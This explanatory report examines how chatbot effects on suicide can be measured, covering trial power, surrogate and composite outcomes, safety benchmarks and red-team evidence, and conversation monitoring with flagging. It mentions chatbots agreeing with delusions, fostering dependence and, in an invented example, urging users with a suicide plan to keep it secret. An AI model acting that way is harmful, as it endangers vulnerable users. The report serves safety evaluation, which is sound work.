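OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the larger comparative studies, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked American adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. They used questionnaires to measure the four main outcomes: loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study.

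Those 981 people contributed 75 person-years. At a rate of 14 suicides per 100,000 person-years, the expected number of suicides among them is 0.0105. The chance of seeing none was about 99% if ChatGPT had no effect on suicide, and about 97% if it tripled everyone's risk (calculation).

Consider a version of this trial in which the 981 people formed two equal groups, one with a chatbot and one without. If nobody in the second group died by suicide, a significant result would require at least six suicides in the first, because if the chatbot had no effect, six suicides would all fall in the same group about 3% of the time, and five would about 6% of the time. For an 80% chance of six or more, the expected number has to be nearly eight. Eight suicides among 490 people in four weeks is about 1,500 times the US rate. Detecting a doubling of the US rate in four weeks would require 2.2 million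 people in each group. With 490 in each, the trial would have to run for about 340 years (calculations).

The trial could not test the effect of using a chatbot because everyone in it used one, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but they note that the time of year could explain this. Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Average use was about five minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night.

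The study by Fang and colleagues could also have missed a death. It excluded anyone who skipped the daily task for three days in a row or returned a weekly survey late, so a participant who died would have counted as a dropout. The paper's main text gives no count of adverse events. The expected number of suicides in four weeks is higher among the 1,558 people who enrolled but did not finish (0.017) than among the 981 who finished, simply because the first group is larger (calculation).

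Other trials have better comparison groups. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), one group talked to the companion chatbot Replika for three weeks while the other played word games. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. Researchers can use designs like these to estimate the effect of having a chatbot at all, at least on mood.

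*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) instead varies the dose, meaning how strongly a model seeks a relationship with the user. The researchers set the dose by adjusting the model's internal activity, on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5. One study exposed 1,506 people once, and 86.5% returned for a follow-up a month later. Another, with repeated exposure, began with 2,028 people. Randomising the dose isolates a single feature that designers control, and it doesn't require a control group to give up chatbots.

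Trials of therapy chatbots recruit people with symptoms, and some of these trials monitor safety more closely. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Limbic Care, an app that delivers CBT exercises through a chatbot. Limbic, which makes the app, employs some of the researchers. The trial randomised 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to six weeks with the app or with a digital workbook that taught the same material. App users opened their material 2.4 times as often and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but symptoms fell by similar amounts in both groups. About 37% of the app group and 38% of the workbook group reported a physical or mental adverse event, and nobody had a serious one.

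As a precaution, McFadyen and colleagues excluded people from their trial who said they were at risk of harming themselves or others, the people most likely to do so. The researchers also learned of adverse events through a weekly survey. If a participant had died, the trial's statistical method would have filled in the missing answers with plausible values based on other participants' answers.

*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence* compares a generative version of the therapy chatbot Woebot with a rule-based version in 160 adults. The study lasted two weeks and had no follow-up, so a suicide in the third week would not have been counted. *The Digital Mirror* summarises a trial in which Heinz and colleagues tested a generative chatbot called Therabot in 210 patients for a month. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* reports that Heinz and colleagues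 noted no adverse events.

| Trial | People | Period | Expected suicides at 14 per 100,000 person-years (calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, single exposure | 1,506 | 1 month | 0.018 |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 28 days | 0.011 |
| McFadyen and colleagues | 540 | 6 weeks | 0.009 |
| Therabot trial | 210 | 1 month | 0.002 |
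| *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence* | 160 | 2 weeks | 0.001 |

The expected number of suicides across the five trials combined is about 0.04. Even if every participant's risk had tripled, there would be an 89% chance of no suicides in any of the trials. The true expected number is probably higher for patients with depression and lower where a trial excluded people at risk, but even if the total were ten times higher, it would still be below one.

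Small trials can still detect changes in mood, because every participant has a score that can rise or fall. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* covers 14 studies, which consistently found short-term reductions in depressive symptoms and gave mixed results for anxiety.

A company with millions of users could run a much larger trial by giving a new version of its product to a random half of them. With five million people in each half for a year, the trial could detect a rise in suicides of about 16% (calculation, assuming 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year). The company would have to match its accounts to death records, and it could not ethically assign people to a version it believed to be more dangerous. The trial would also compare only the two versions, so it would not detect any harm common to both.

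### The same limit in suicide prevention

Researchers need as many deaths to show that an intervention prevents suicide as to show that it causes harm. In *Looking to the Future*, O’Connor and Portzky (2018) asked 32 experts from 12 countries to name the main challenges in their field. The most common answer was that suicides are too rare and samples too small for reliable data. O’Connor and Portzky write that almost all clinical trials have had too little power to detect a change in suicide rates, and at best have used suicide attempts as the main outcome.

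Later reviews suggest that little has changed. Shi, Sutori and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness and gender-tailoring of suicide prevention interventions for men*, found 17 articles on 14 programmes. Only one study counted suicide deaths, and none occurred. When nobody dies in either arm of a trial, the relative risk is zero divided by zero, so the standard methods of pooling relative risks leave the trial out. That result could occur whether the programme halved the suicide rate or doubled it.

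Pooling trials has not yet solved the problem either. *Digital Interventions for Suicide Prevention* (Burr, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combined 16 randomised trials of apps and online programmes, with 5,426 participants in all, and found a small reduction in suicidal thoughts. Only a third of the trials reported suicidal behaviour, too few for a combined estimate. Even if all 5,426 people had been observed for a full year and had died at 340 per 100,000, the overestimate calculated earlier for people with suicidal thoughts, there would have been about 18 deaths in both arms together. Detecting a treatment that halves the rate requires about 47 deaths in the untreated arm alone (calculation).

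A Dutch project shows what is needed to study deaths directly. Hofstra, Elfeddali and colleagues (2019), in *A regional systems intervention for suicide prevention in the Netherlands (SUPREMOCOL)*, planned to lower the suicide rate by 20% in Noord-Brabant, a province of about 2.5 million people. Doctors, schools, railway staff and others would register people who seemed to be at risk, and mental health services would see them quickly and then telephone them at intervals for a year. The programme would start in five areas one after another, a design called a *stepped wedge*, so that areas still waiting could serve as a comparison. The data on deaths would come from coroners and the national statistics office, so the count would not depend on people answering a survey.

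Hofstra and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 184 suicides a year for 80% power. The province had 365 in 2017, so they considered the study feasible. Their figure fits a test in which the comparison rate is known exactly:

(1.96 + 0.84 × √0.8)² / 0.2² = 184

But the number of suicides in the comparison year also varies by chance. With the two-group formula, the study needs about 353 suicides in the year before the programme and 283 in the year after (calculation). An entire province has just about that many suicides a year.

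Even then, trends as well as chance can distort the result. Suicides in Noord-Brabant rose 25% in three years without any programme, from 293 in 2014 to 365 in 2017. That increase is larger than the effect the researchers hoped to detect. In a simple before-and-after comparison, a trend of that size, up or down, could easily make a programme look like a failure or a success, so they also planned to compare the province with the rest of the country. Anyone who compares suicide rates before and after a chatbot's launch has the same problem, but no staggered start to help separate the effect from the trend.

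### Reading a null result

The earlier example of 200,000 users and 200,000 non-users, with 24 deaths against 20, gives a null result. The estimated excess among users is 2 deaths per 100,000 person-years, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 fewer to 8.5 more (calculation). Since the base rate was 10, the study is compatible with a chatbot that prevents nearly half of its users' suicides and with one that increases them by 85%. It would not support a company's claim that "users were no more likely to die by suicide". The upper end of the interval is the useful part of the result, because the study excludes increases larger than that.

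To claim that a product is safe enough, researchers have to decide beforehand on the *margin*, the smallest increase in harm that would matter. In a *non-inferiority test*, they conclude that the product is not unacceptably worse than the alternative if the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below the margin. An *equivalence test* has a margin on each side, so it also has to exclude a large benefit. A non-inferiority test is usually the natural choice for a question about harm, because a large benefit would not make the product unacceptable.

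If the chatbot truly has no effect, the person-years needed in each group for an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test are

T = 7.85 × 2 × r0 / margin²

With a base rate of 14 per 100,000 and a margin of 2 per 100,000, the study needs about 5.5 million people per group. A margin of 14 per 100,000, which allows any increase smaller than a doubling of the base rate, needs only 112,000 per group (calculations). The choice of margin is partly ethical. Among 1.2 billion users, an excess just under 2 per 100,000 would mean almost 24,000 deaths a year, and a developer who proposes that margin should have to defend it.

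Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they could choose one that the results meet. In the example above, the upper limit was 8.5 per 100,000. A company that knew this could declare a margin of 9 and report that its product had met the standard.

McFadyen and colleagues planned the Limbic Care trial as a non-inferiority trial but analysed it as a superiority trial, which tests whether the groups differ. They found no significant difference in adverse events and concluded that the app's safety was comparable to the workbook's. The published percentages give a 95% interval for the difference that runs from about 10 percentage points fewer people with an adverse event in the app group to 7 points more (calculated for this report, without the adjustment for missing surveys). Whether 7 points is tolerable depends on what the events were, and many were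 infections, injuries or stress at work. "Comparable" is a fair if loose description for ordinary complaints, but the result gives no information about suicide.

McFadyen and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of 8.9 in favour of no difference. A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio in which one of the hypotheses covers a range of effects. Here, the data were 8.9 times as probable under equal risk as under a default spread of possible differences, some of them large. This is evidence against a large difference, but it does not exclude a small one, which would fit the data almost as well as no difference.

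After a null result, some researchers calculate the study's power from the difference they observed. In the example with 24 and 20 deaths, this "observed power" is 9% (calculation). It is only the p-value in another form. (The p-value, here 0.55, is the probability of a difference at least this large if the chatbot has no effect.) A result exactly on the 5% threshold has an observed power of about 50%, so every non-significant result has less, and the calculation will always suggest that the study was too small.

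A power calculation is informative when the effect size it assumes comes from outside the data. With 200,000 person-years in each group and a base rate of 10 per 100,000 person-years, the minimum detectable effect at 80% power is a relative risk of about 2.1 (calculation). A reader could therefore tell before the study began that it was too small to reliably detect a 20% rise. Once the data are in, the confidence interval is a better guide to which effects the study rules out.

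### When a weak study does find something

When a small study reports a significant increase, its estimate of that increase is almost certainly too high, even though finding one with so few people may make the result seem more impressive.

Suppose that a chatbot raises the suicide rate by 20%, from 10 to 12 per 100,000, and that many teams each study 200,000 users and 200,000 non-users. On average, they find 4 extra deaths among the users. But a difference must be about 13 deaths to be statistically significant, so a team that observes the true difference gets a null result. About 9% of the teams get a significant result. The teams that find a significant increase see 16 extra deaths on average, four times the true number, which suggests that the chatbot raises the rate by about 80%. About one in eighteen of the significant results wrongly suggests that the chatbot prevents suicides (calculations).

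Even if each of those teams did everything correctly, looking only at results that passed the significance threshold exaggerates the effect, and the exaggeration gets worse as power falls. In a trial as small as the one by OpenAI and MIT, the least extreme significant result would be six deaths in one group and none in the other, which implies an infinite relative risk.

The bias affects the public record because journals, reporters and companies prefer a clear finding to an inconclusive one. If only the significant results become known, a real 20% increase will look like an 80% increase. It would help to register studies in advance, publish null results, and treat any dramatic first estimate as provisional until a larger study has checked it. Claims that a chatbot prevents suicide call for the same caution, because they are subject to the same bias and usually come from people selling a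 product.

### A net effect of zero

Even a very large, perfectly run trial measures only the system's net effect, the number of deaths it causes minus the number it prevents. Both numbers could be large even if the difference between them is small.

In a hypothetical population of 10 million people who use a chatbot for a year, 1,400 would have died by suicide without it, or 14 per 100,000. Of these deaths, 280 would have been among 200,000 people with a condition that makes them unusually vulnerable. The chatbot reinforces this group's despair and doubles their risk, so 560 of them die. The other 9.8 million would have had 1,120 suicides, but the chatbot gives many of them something to talk to at night and lowers the group's risk by a quarter, so 840 die. The total is still 1,400. A trial would find a relative risk of 1, and a larger trial would only estimate it more precisely.

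Researchers could detect the harm by comparing vulnerable users with vulnerable non-users. At a base rate of 140 per 100,000, they would need only about 17,000 person-years per group to detect the doubling (calculation). But they would have to know which group to study and specify it before seeing the results, because anyone who searches enough subgroups will almost certainly find one in which users have a higher death rate by chance.

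The same cancelling can occur inside any subgroup, and no trial can rule it out completely, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the chatbot. If the suicide rate is 14 per 100,000 in both arms, the chatbot may have affected nobody, or it may have caused every suicide among its users and prevented every suicide that would have occurred among them without it. Among the 10 million users, it could therefore have caused anywhere from 0 to 1,400 deaths. The upper figure is absurd, but the trial data alone do not exclude it. Narrowing the range requires other evidence, such as what the chatbot wrote to the people who died and what is known about how suicidal crises develop.

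## Measuring commoner outcomes or higher-risk people instead

Researchers who cannot observe millions of people can measure a more common outcome, such as suicidal thoughts, or combine several outcomes. They can also recruit people at high risk of suicide, or test a model's replies using simulated users in crisis instead of human participants. These studies can be far smaller, but researchers need an extra assumption to draw conclusions about deaths from the results.

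The table shows how much smaller a study designed to detect a 20% rise could be if it measured more common outcomes or higher-risk people. The calculations use the base rates given earlier, with 5% two-sided significance and 80% power.

| What the study counts | Base rate per 100,000 a year | Person-years per group |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide deaths, general population | 14 | 3.1 million |
| Suicide deaths after psychiatric discharge | 420 | 103,000 |
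| Adults who attempt suicide | 830 | 52,000 |
| Adults who seriously consider suicide | 5,400 | 7,500 |

### When a surrogate works and when it misleads

A *surrogate outcome* is a more frequent outcome that researchers measure in place of the rare one. It is valid if the system's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the rare act. A correlation between the two outcomes is not enough. Yellow fingers are correlated with lung cancer because smoking causes both, but scrubbing the fingers would not prevent cancer. Likewise, people with suicidal thoughts die by suicide more often than other people, but a product that reduces the thoughts might not reduce the deaths.

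Suppose that 140 people in a population of a million would die by suicide in a year without a chatbot. Most would be among the 5,000 people who have a plan, and few among the 45,000 with passing suicidal thoughts. Chatbot A comforts people with passing thoughts, and a third of them stop having them. But it also encourages people with a plan to keep it secret, and their risk of death rises from 2% to 3%. Chatbot B reduces the number of people in each group by 30% and does not change the risk for anyone still in either group.

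| Invented example, one million people | No chatbot | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with passing thoughts (deaths) | 45,000 (18) | 30,000 (12) | 31,500 (13) |
| People with a plan (deaths) | 5,000 (100) | 5,000 (150) | 3,500 (70) |
| People with no suicidal thoughts (deaths) | 950,000 (22) | 965,000 (22) | 965,000 (22) |
| All people with suicidal thoughts | 50,000 | 35,000 | 35,000 |
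| All deaths | 140 | 184 | 105 |

Chatbots A and B both reduce suicidal thoughts by 30%. A trial with 2,800 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction, but researchers would expect less than one death in either group. They would therefore report the same benefit for both chatbots, although A raises deaths by 31% and B lowers them by 25%. Detecting the extra deaths from A would take about 1.3 million people per group (calculations).

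In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out a strict version of the condition for drug trials, requiring that the treatment make no further difference to the outcome among people with the same value of the surrogate. Chatbot B meets this condition because 0.24% of people with suicidal thoughts die with or without it. Chatbot A fails it because 0.46% of them die with that chatbot. Kaur's looser condition for AI evaluations is that a proxy predict the real outcome in the population the claim is about.

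Researchers can check either version of the assumption only with trials that record both the surrogate and enough deaths, and no chatbot trial has come close to doing so. For now, the assumption has to rest on an argument about how the product affects people. Choosing a better surrogate helps somewhat. Counting people with a plan would not have revealed chatbot A's harm, since their number stayed at 5,000, but counting attempts probably would have.

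Surveys of suicidal thoughts also depend on what people are willing to report. Someone who gets used to discussing suicide with a chatbot may answer a questionnaire more frankly, which would look like harm. Someone who dislikes the chatbot's crisis banners may learn not to mention suicidal thoughts, which would look like a benefit.

### Composite outcomes

A *composite outcome* counts a person as having had an event if any of several outcomes occurred, such as suicide, a suicide attempt or a hospital visit for self-harm. This gives the study more events while still including deaths. To apply the result to deaths, researchers must assume that the system affects all the components in roughly the same way.

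The most common component of a composite outcome dominates the total. If a composite combines suicides (14 per 100,000 people a year) and attempts (830), deaths make up less than 2% of it. A chatbot that doubled suicides and cut attempts by 10% would lower the composite by about 8% (calculation), and a company could truthfully advertise "fewer suicidal events". Adding suicidal thoughts would reduce deaths to an even smaller share, close to zero. Researchers who use a composite should therefore publish each component separately, even if most are too rare to test.

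Drug research often uses a composite outcome called "suicidality", which combines suicidal thoughts with suicidal behaviour. In *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, Pies and Dawson (2026) object that this puts mild thoughts and life-threatening attempts into one number. They cite a meta-analysis of more than 70 studies in which suicidal thoughts were a poor predictor of later suicide. Many people who died by suicide had not reported such thoughts, and most people who reported them did not die by suicide.

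### The antidepressant warning

Regulators used this composite to decide whether antidepressants endanger children. In 2003 the British Committee on Safety of Medicines warned against treating depressed patients under 18 with paroxetine, after the manufacturer reported safety concerns. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then pooled 24 placebo-controlled trials of nine antidepressants in children and adolescents.

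The trials lasted 4 to 16 weeks and included over 4,400 patients. About 4% of patients on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo, and nobody died by suicide, according to the label text in Psychiatric News' *Text of Black-Box Warning*. If the two groups were equal in size, that is about 88 patients against 44, a difference that chance would very rarely produce (calculation). The estimated effect varies by analysis. Psychiatric Times' *Reexamining the Link Between Antidepressants and Suicidality in Children and Adolescents* gives a relative risk of 1.95 across all disorders and 1.66 for major depression, while *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* cites another analysis that found 3% against 2%.

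The absence of suicides, by contrast, is almost uninformative. Even if every trial had lasted the full 16 weeks, the 2,200 patients on a drug would have contributed only about 680 person-years. The upper bound on their suicide rate would be 440 per 100,000 person-years, about 30 times the American rate (calculation).

In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, for all antidepressants. Under the warning, doctors should weigh the risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour against the clinical need, and watch young patients closely after they start treatment. The FDA extended the warning in 2007 to young adults up to age 24 (Patient Care Online, 2024).

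Some researchers believe that the warning caused deaths by frightening doctors and parents away from treatment. Howell, in *The potential danger of unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, summarises a 2024 systematic review that reached this conclusion. The review found that mental health care declined after the warnings, while poisonings with psychiatric drugs and suicide deaths increased. *Too Many Avoidable Suicides Occur Worldwide in Young Patients* likewise attributes fewer prescriptions, less suicidality and more completed suicides to the warning. If that is correct, the warning was a real-life equivalent of chatbot A, improving the surrogate but increasing deaths.

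Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020) argue in *Duty to Warn* that the trials justified the warning, and they dispute the research attributing additional suicides to it. They also say that a study that found no increased risk in young people on fluoxetine probably used an invalid measure of suicidality.

The dispute about deaths is mainly over whether the warning caused the changes that followed it. Randomised trials compared drugs with placebos, but nobody randomised countries or clinics to receive a warning. Linking the warning to later deaths therefore means relying on trends over time, which are as hard to interpret here as in Noord-Brabant.

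The effect of the drugs themselves on the number of deaths is also disputed. Pies and Dawson reviewed 13 studies with data on individual patients and concluded that antidepressants appear protective in adults and do not increase completed suicides in younger people. They acknowledge that suicides are rare in these studies and that sicker patients are more likely to get a prescription, which can make a drug look dangerous. Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA, found the evidence insufficient to conclude that prescribing was raising the youth suicide rate, which is weaker than finding that it was not.

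The trials are good evidence that antidepressants increase reported suicidal thoughts or behaviour in some young patients during the first months. They do not show whether the drugs cause or prevent deaths in that age group. More than twenty years later, regulators are still working on how to describe the risk. In October 2026 the British regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced a new boxed warning for the leaflets that come with antidepressants, and said it aimed to clarify existing warnings, not to discourage use.

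A null result on the same kind of composite recently led to the opposite decision. Labels for three weight-loss drugs (Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound) warned of suicidal thoughts and behaviour, partly because of reports about older weight-loss medicines. In January 2024 the FDA had found no link but could not rule out that "a small risk may exist", according to The Independent's *Popular weight-loss drugs shouldn't carry suicide warnings, FDA says*. The agency then pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients. It also compared intentional self-harm among about 2.2 million people with diabetes who had started either one of these drugs or another kind of diabetes medicine. Neither analysis showed an increased risk, and the FDA (2026) asked the manufacturers to remove the warning.

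That is much stronger evidence than any chatbot trial has produced, and it required two analyses with different weaknesses. But the FDA's announcement does not give the largest increase that the data exclude, so a small increase in risk could still exist. Deaths would also have been a small share of the events counted in either outcome.

### Recruiting people at high risk, or screening them out

In an *enriched sample*, researchers recruit people who are unusually likely to have the event, so they can count deaths instead of a surrogate. At the rate after psychiatric discharge, 420 per 100,000 person-years, detecting a doubling takes 5,600 person-years per group, compared with 168,000 in the general population. With follow-up as short as in the Copenhagen study, that means around 16,000 discharges per group (calculations). A country with good national registers could reach that number within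 a few years.

Applying the result to ordinary users assumes that the relative risk is the same for them. If it is, a doubling among discharged patients means 14 extra deaths per 100,000 ordinary users a year. But if the harm arises only when a chatbot agrees with psychotic delusions, ordinary users might have almost no extra risk. The relative risk could also be higher for some ordinary users. A lonely teenager with no diagnosis, for example, may have none of the supervision that discharged patients get from doctors and relatives.

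Researchers would also have an ethical duty to watch participants in danger closely and step in during a crisis, which should lower the number of deaths in both groups. The trial would then test chatbot use under supervision, which few chatbot users have. Researchers could reduce the ethical problem by comparing the current product with a version they expect to be safer.

Most drug trials screen out suicidal patients, which is the reverse of enrichment. Khan, Fahl Mar and colleagues (2018) show how much this may matter in *Decreased suicide rates in recent antidepressant clinical trials*. They used FDA safety data on 14 antidepressants for adults, covering 40,857 patients, to compare drugs approved in the 1990s with those approved from 2002 onwards.

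| Rate per 100,000 person-years | Approved 1991–1998 | Approved 2002–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicides, on the drug | 644 (36 deaths) | 26 (1 death) |
| Suicides, on placebo | 471 (4 deaths) | 174 (1 death) |
| Suicide attempts, on the drug | 3,976 | 645 |
| Suicide attempts, on placebo | 3,538 | 523 |

Better drugs probably do not explain the fall in attempts, which was about as large on placebo. The average age and the share of women hardly changed, and the suicide rate in the United States was rising. Khan and colleagues suggest that trial staff had become better at excluding suicidal patients, with the help of new screening questionnaires. They could not check this directly because drug companies keep their trial protocols confidential.

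Screening protects participants, but it also removes most of the events. To detect a doubling of suicides, a trial needs about 3,700 person-years per group at a base rate of 644 and about 91,000 at a base rate of 26 (calculation). The lower rate is very uncertain because it comes from one death. The later placebo rate also comes from one death, and that patient had not yet taken a first dose.

The result also applies to fewer kinds of people. A trial that excludes everyone with suicidal thoughts can show at most that a product is safe for people without such thoughts. The same limit applies to the Limbic Care trial.

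Annual rates calculated from short trials may also be too high. *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk* gives an average of 862 suicides per 100,000 a year across large meta-analyses of antidepressant trials, 66 times the rate in the general population. The paper attributes this partly to converting a few weeks of observation into an annual rate. Patients often join a trial when they are at their worst, so the risk in those weeks may not last all year.

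### Testing replies in simulated crises

Tests of a model's replies put nobody in danger, and a developer can run thousands of simulated crises in a day. But to draw conclusions about deaths, researchers have to assume that the simulated users behave like real ones, that the scoring identifies harmful replies, and that those replies change what people do.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, examined the scoring in VERA-MH, a benchmark from their employer, Spring Health. Language models played ten invented users with different levels of suicide risk in 90 conversations with three general-purpose chatbots. Three clinicians rated each conversation for five kinds of chatbot behaviour, such as noticing the risk and guiding the user to human care. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect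 agreement. A language model using the same scoring guide had an agreement of 0.81 with the clinicians' consensus.

This is good evidence that different raters apply the guide in the same way, but not that a low score leads to harm, because no real user was involved. The clinicians also gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism. Bentley and colleagues warn against treating the benchmark as a comprehensive certification.

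A test can also stop too early in the conversation. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (September 2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. Each simulated user mentioned suicidal thoughts, refused every suggestion to seek outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject. In 99.7% of conversations the chatbot recommended outside help in its first reply, so a test that ended there would have found almost no difference between the chatbots.

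Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending outside help through an average of 0.01 refusals, compared with 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In all five cases where the researchers tested two versions of the same chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner. The ranking also depends on which behaviour the researchers score. Claude models asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal, although they rarely recommended outside help. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about it in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject.

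Nobody knows which of these behaviours saves more lives. Nepal and colleagues point out that most people who see a crisis line while searching online about suicide don't call it, and that programmes to encourage help-seeking have improved people's attitudes but not, on average, their behaviour. It is still unclear how persistent a chatbot should be, so a higher persistence score may not mean a safer product.

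### What a clean benchmark shows

Many safety benchmarks contain a fixed list of harmful requests, and a clean result means the model gave no harmful reply. In a July 2026 preprint from a company laboratory, APIsec Research Labs, Kaur calculates that a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful replies in that test. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would still have a 59% chance of a clean result. The benchmark would need about 3,000 prompts, by the rule of three, to bring that chance below 5%.

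A test that finds no harmful replies is stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones. If a model gave harmful replies to 1% of such prompts, it would have only a 0.5% chance of giving none across all 520. Kaur therefore holds that benchmarks have some value.

These numbers assume that the prompts are independent and resemble what users write. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so real attacks might resemble the benchmarks more closely. If a model fails only after hours of intimate conversation, a test of single requests won't detect the failure, however many requests it contains.

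Testers who adapt to a model's replies can learn more from fewer attempts. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. The campaign is nine times as likely to fail if the model is safe, so a failure provides about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 prompts without a harmful reply would provide that the rate of such replies is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. Testers can estimate the 90% figure by attacking a model they know is unsafe. Kaur says laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the success rate of attacks on them.

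Even a perfectly measured rate of bad replies is not a rate of deaths. To get from one to the other, a researcher needs the number of people in danger who receive a bad reply and the amount by which it changes their chance of dying:

extra deaths = people at risk × share who get a bad reply × added risk of death per bad reply

OpenAI has estimated that about 1.2 million users a week show signs of a suicide plan or intent, a figure cited by Bentley and colleagues. Suppose that 0.57% of them receive one bad reply each week, or about 356,000 replies a year. If each bad reply adds 1 in 1,000 to the user's risk of suicide, that means 356 extra deaths a year. If it adds 1 in 100,000, that means between 3 and 4 (calculations). A benchmark estimates only the rate of bad replies, and no study has measured how much each one adds to the risk. The formula also leaves out harm from replies that a rater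 would approve of, such as friendly conversations that gradually replace a user's friends.

Some test sets are difficult on purpose, and their error rates should not be read as estimates for ordinary use either. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model on sets built around cases that OpenAI's existing models had handled badly. On conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% in August to 93% in October, and on unhealthy emotional dependence it rose from 51% to 98%. OpenAI states that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so the August result does not mean that the model failed 73% of users with psychosis.

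Suppose a model replies badly in 100 of 10,000 conversations with distressed users, and its developer turns those 100 into a test. The model's error rate on the original replies is 100% because the developer selected only failures, although its rate in ordinary use is 1%. Because a language model's replies vary, the same model might do well in half of the cases when the developer runs the test again. Its score would then rise from 0% to 50% without any change to the model. This effect can account for part of a measured improvement on a difficult test set. The developer can estimate how much by running the old version several times or by comparing both versions on a fresh random sample of real conversations.

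## Monitoring conversations when true cases are rare

After release, a developer has millions of real conversations and no longer depends on simulated users. It can search all of them every day for signs that someone is in danger, which no clinical trial could afford to do. But when true cases are rare, most of the conversations a detector flags are false positives.

### What a developer can see

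OpenAI describes its process in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Automated tools, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag accounts or conversations. Trained staff then read the flagged material in context, along with any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

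Each step leaves a record, so the company can count messages, flags, bans and referrals. But it usually learns what the person did next only from the police, a relative, a journalist or a lawyer.

Police requests can identify only a small share of suicides among users. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, of which 28 were emergencies. Among 800 million weekly users, some 36,000 would have died by suicide in those six months at about the world rate. Even if every request had concerned a different suicide, which is certainly not the case, the requests would have covered about 2% of the deaths (calculation).

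### OpenAI's estimates

The best-known figures on how often users show signs of danger come from OpenAI's October 2025 post, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*.

| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages | Users a week among 800 million (calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
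| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because some users show more than one sign. The two percentages in the first row use different definitions, so dividing one by the other would be meaningless. A weekly share also doesn't determine the yearly one. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning each week, the yearly share could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to 7.8%, if they are different people each week (calculation).

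OpenAI calls these figures initial estimates and warns that small differences in measurement can change them significantly when events are this rare. Its later post *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives no new prevalence figures, but it describes how ChatGPT now keeps short "safety summaries" of earlier conversations so that it can recognise a risk that shows only across several of them. If OpenAI also used this information to count users at risk, the measured share would probably rise even if the users had not changed.

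### How many flags are real

A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of true cases that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. To judge how likely a flag is to be right, a reviewer needs a third measure, the *positive predictive value*, which is the share of flagged cases that are real. It depends heavily on how common true cases are.

Take a million users in one week, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A detector with 95% sensitivity flags 1,425 of them and misses 75. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people. Only 1,425 of the 11,410 flags are real, or about one in eight. As a formula:

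positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

For 800 million users, that would be 9.1 million flags a week. Reading them at five minutes each would take about 19,000 people working full-time (calculation).

OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, where it calls positive predictive value *precision* and sensitivity *recall*. The company has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

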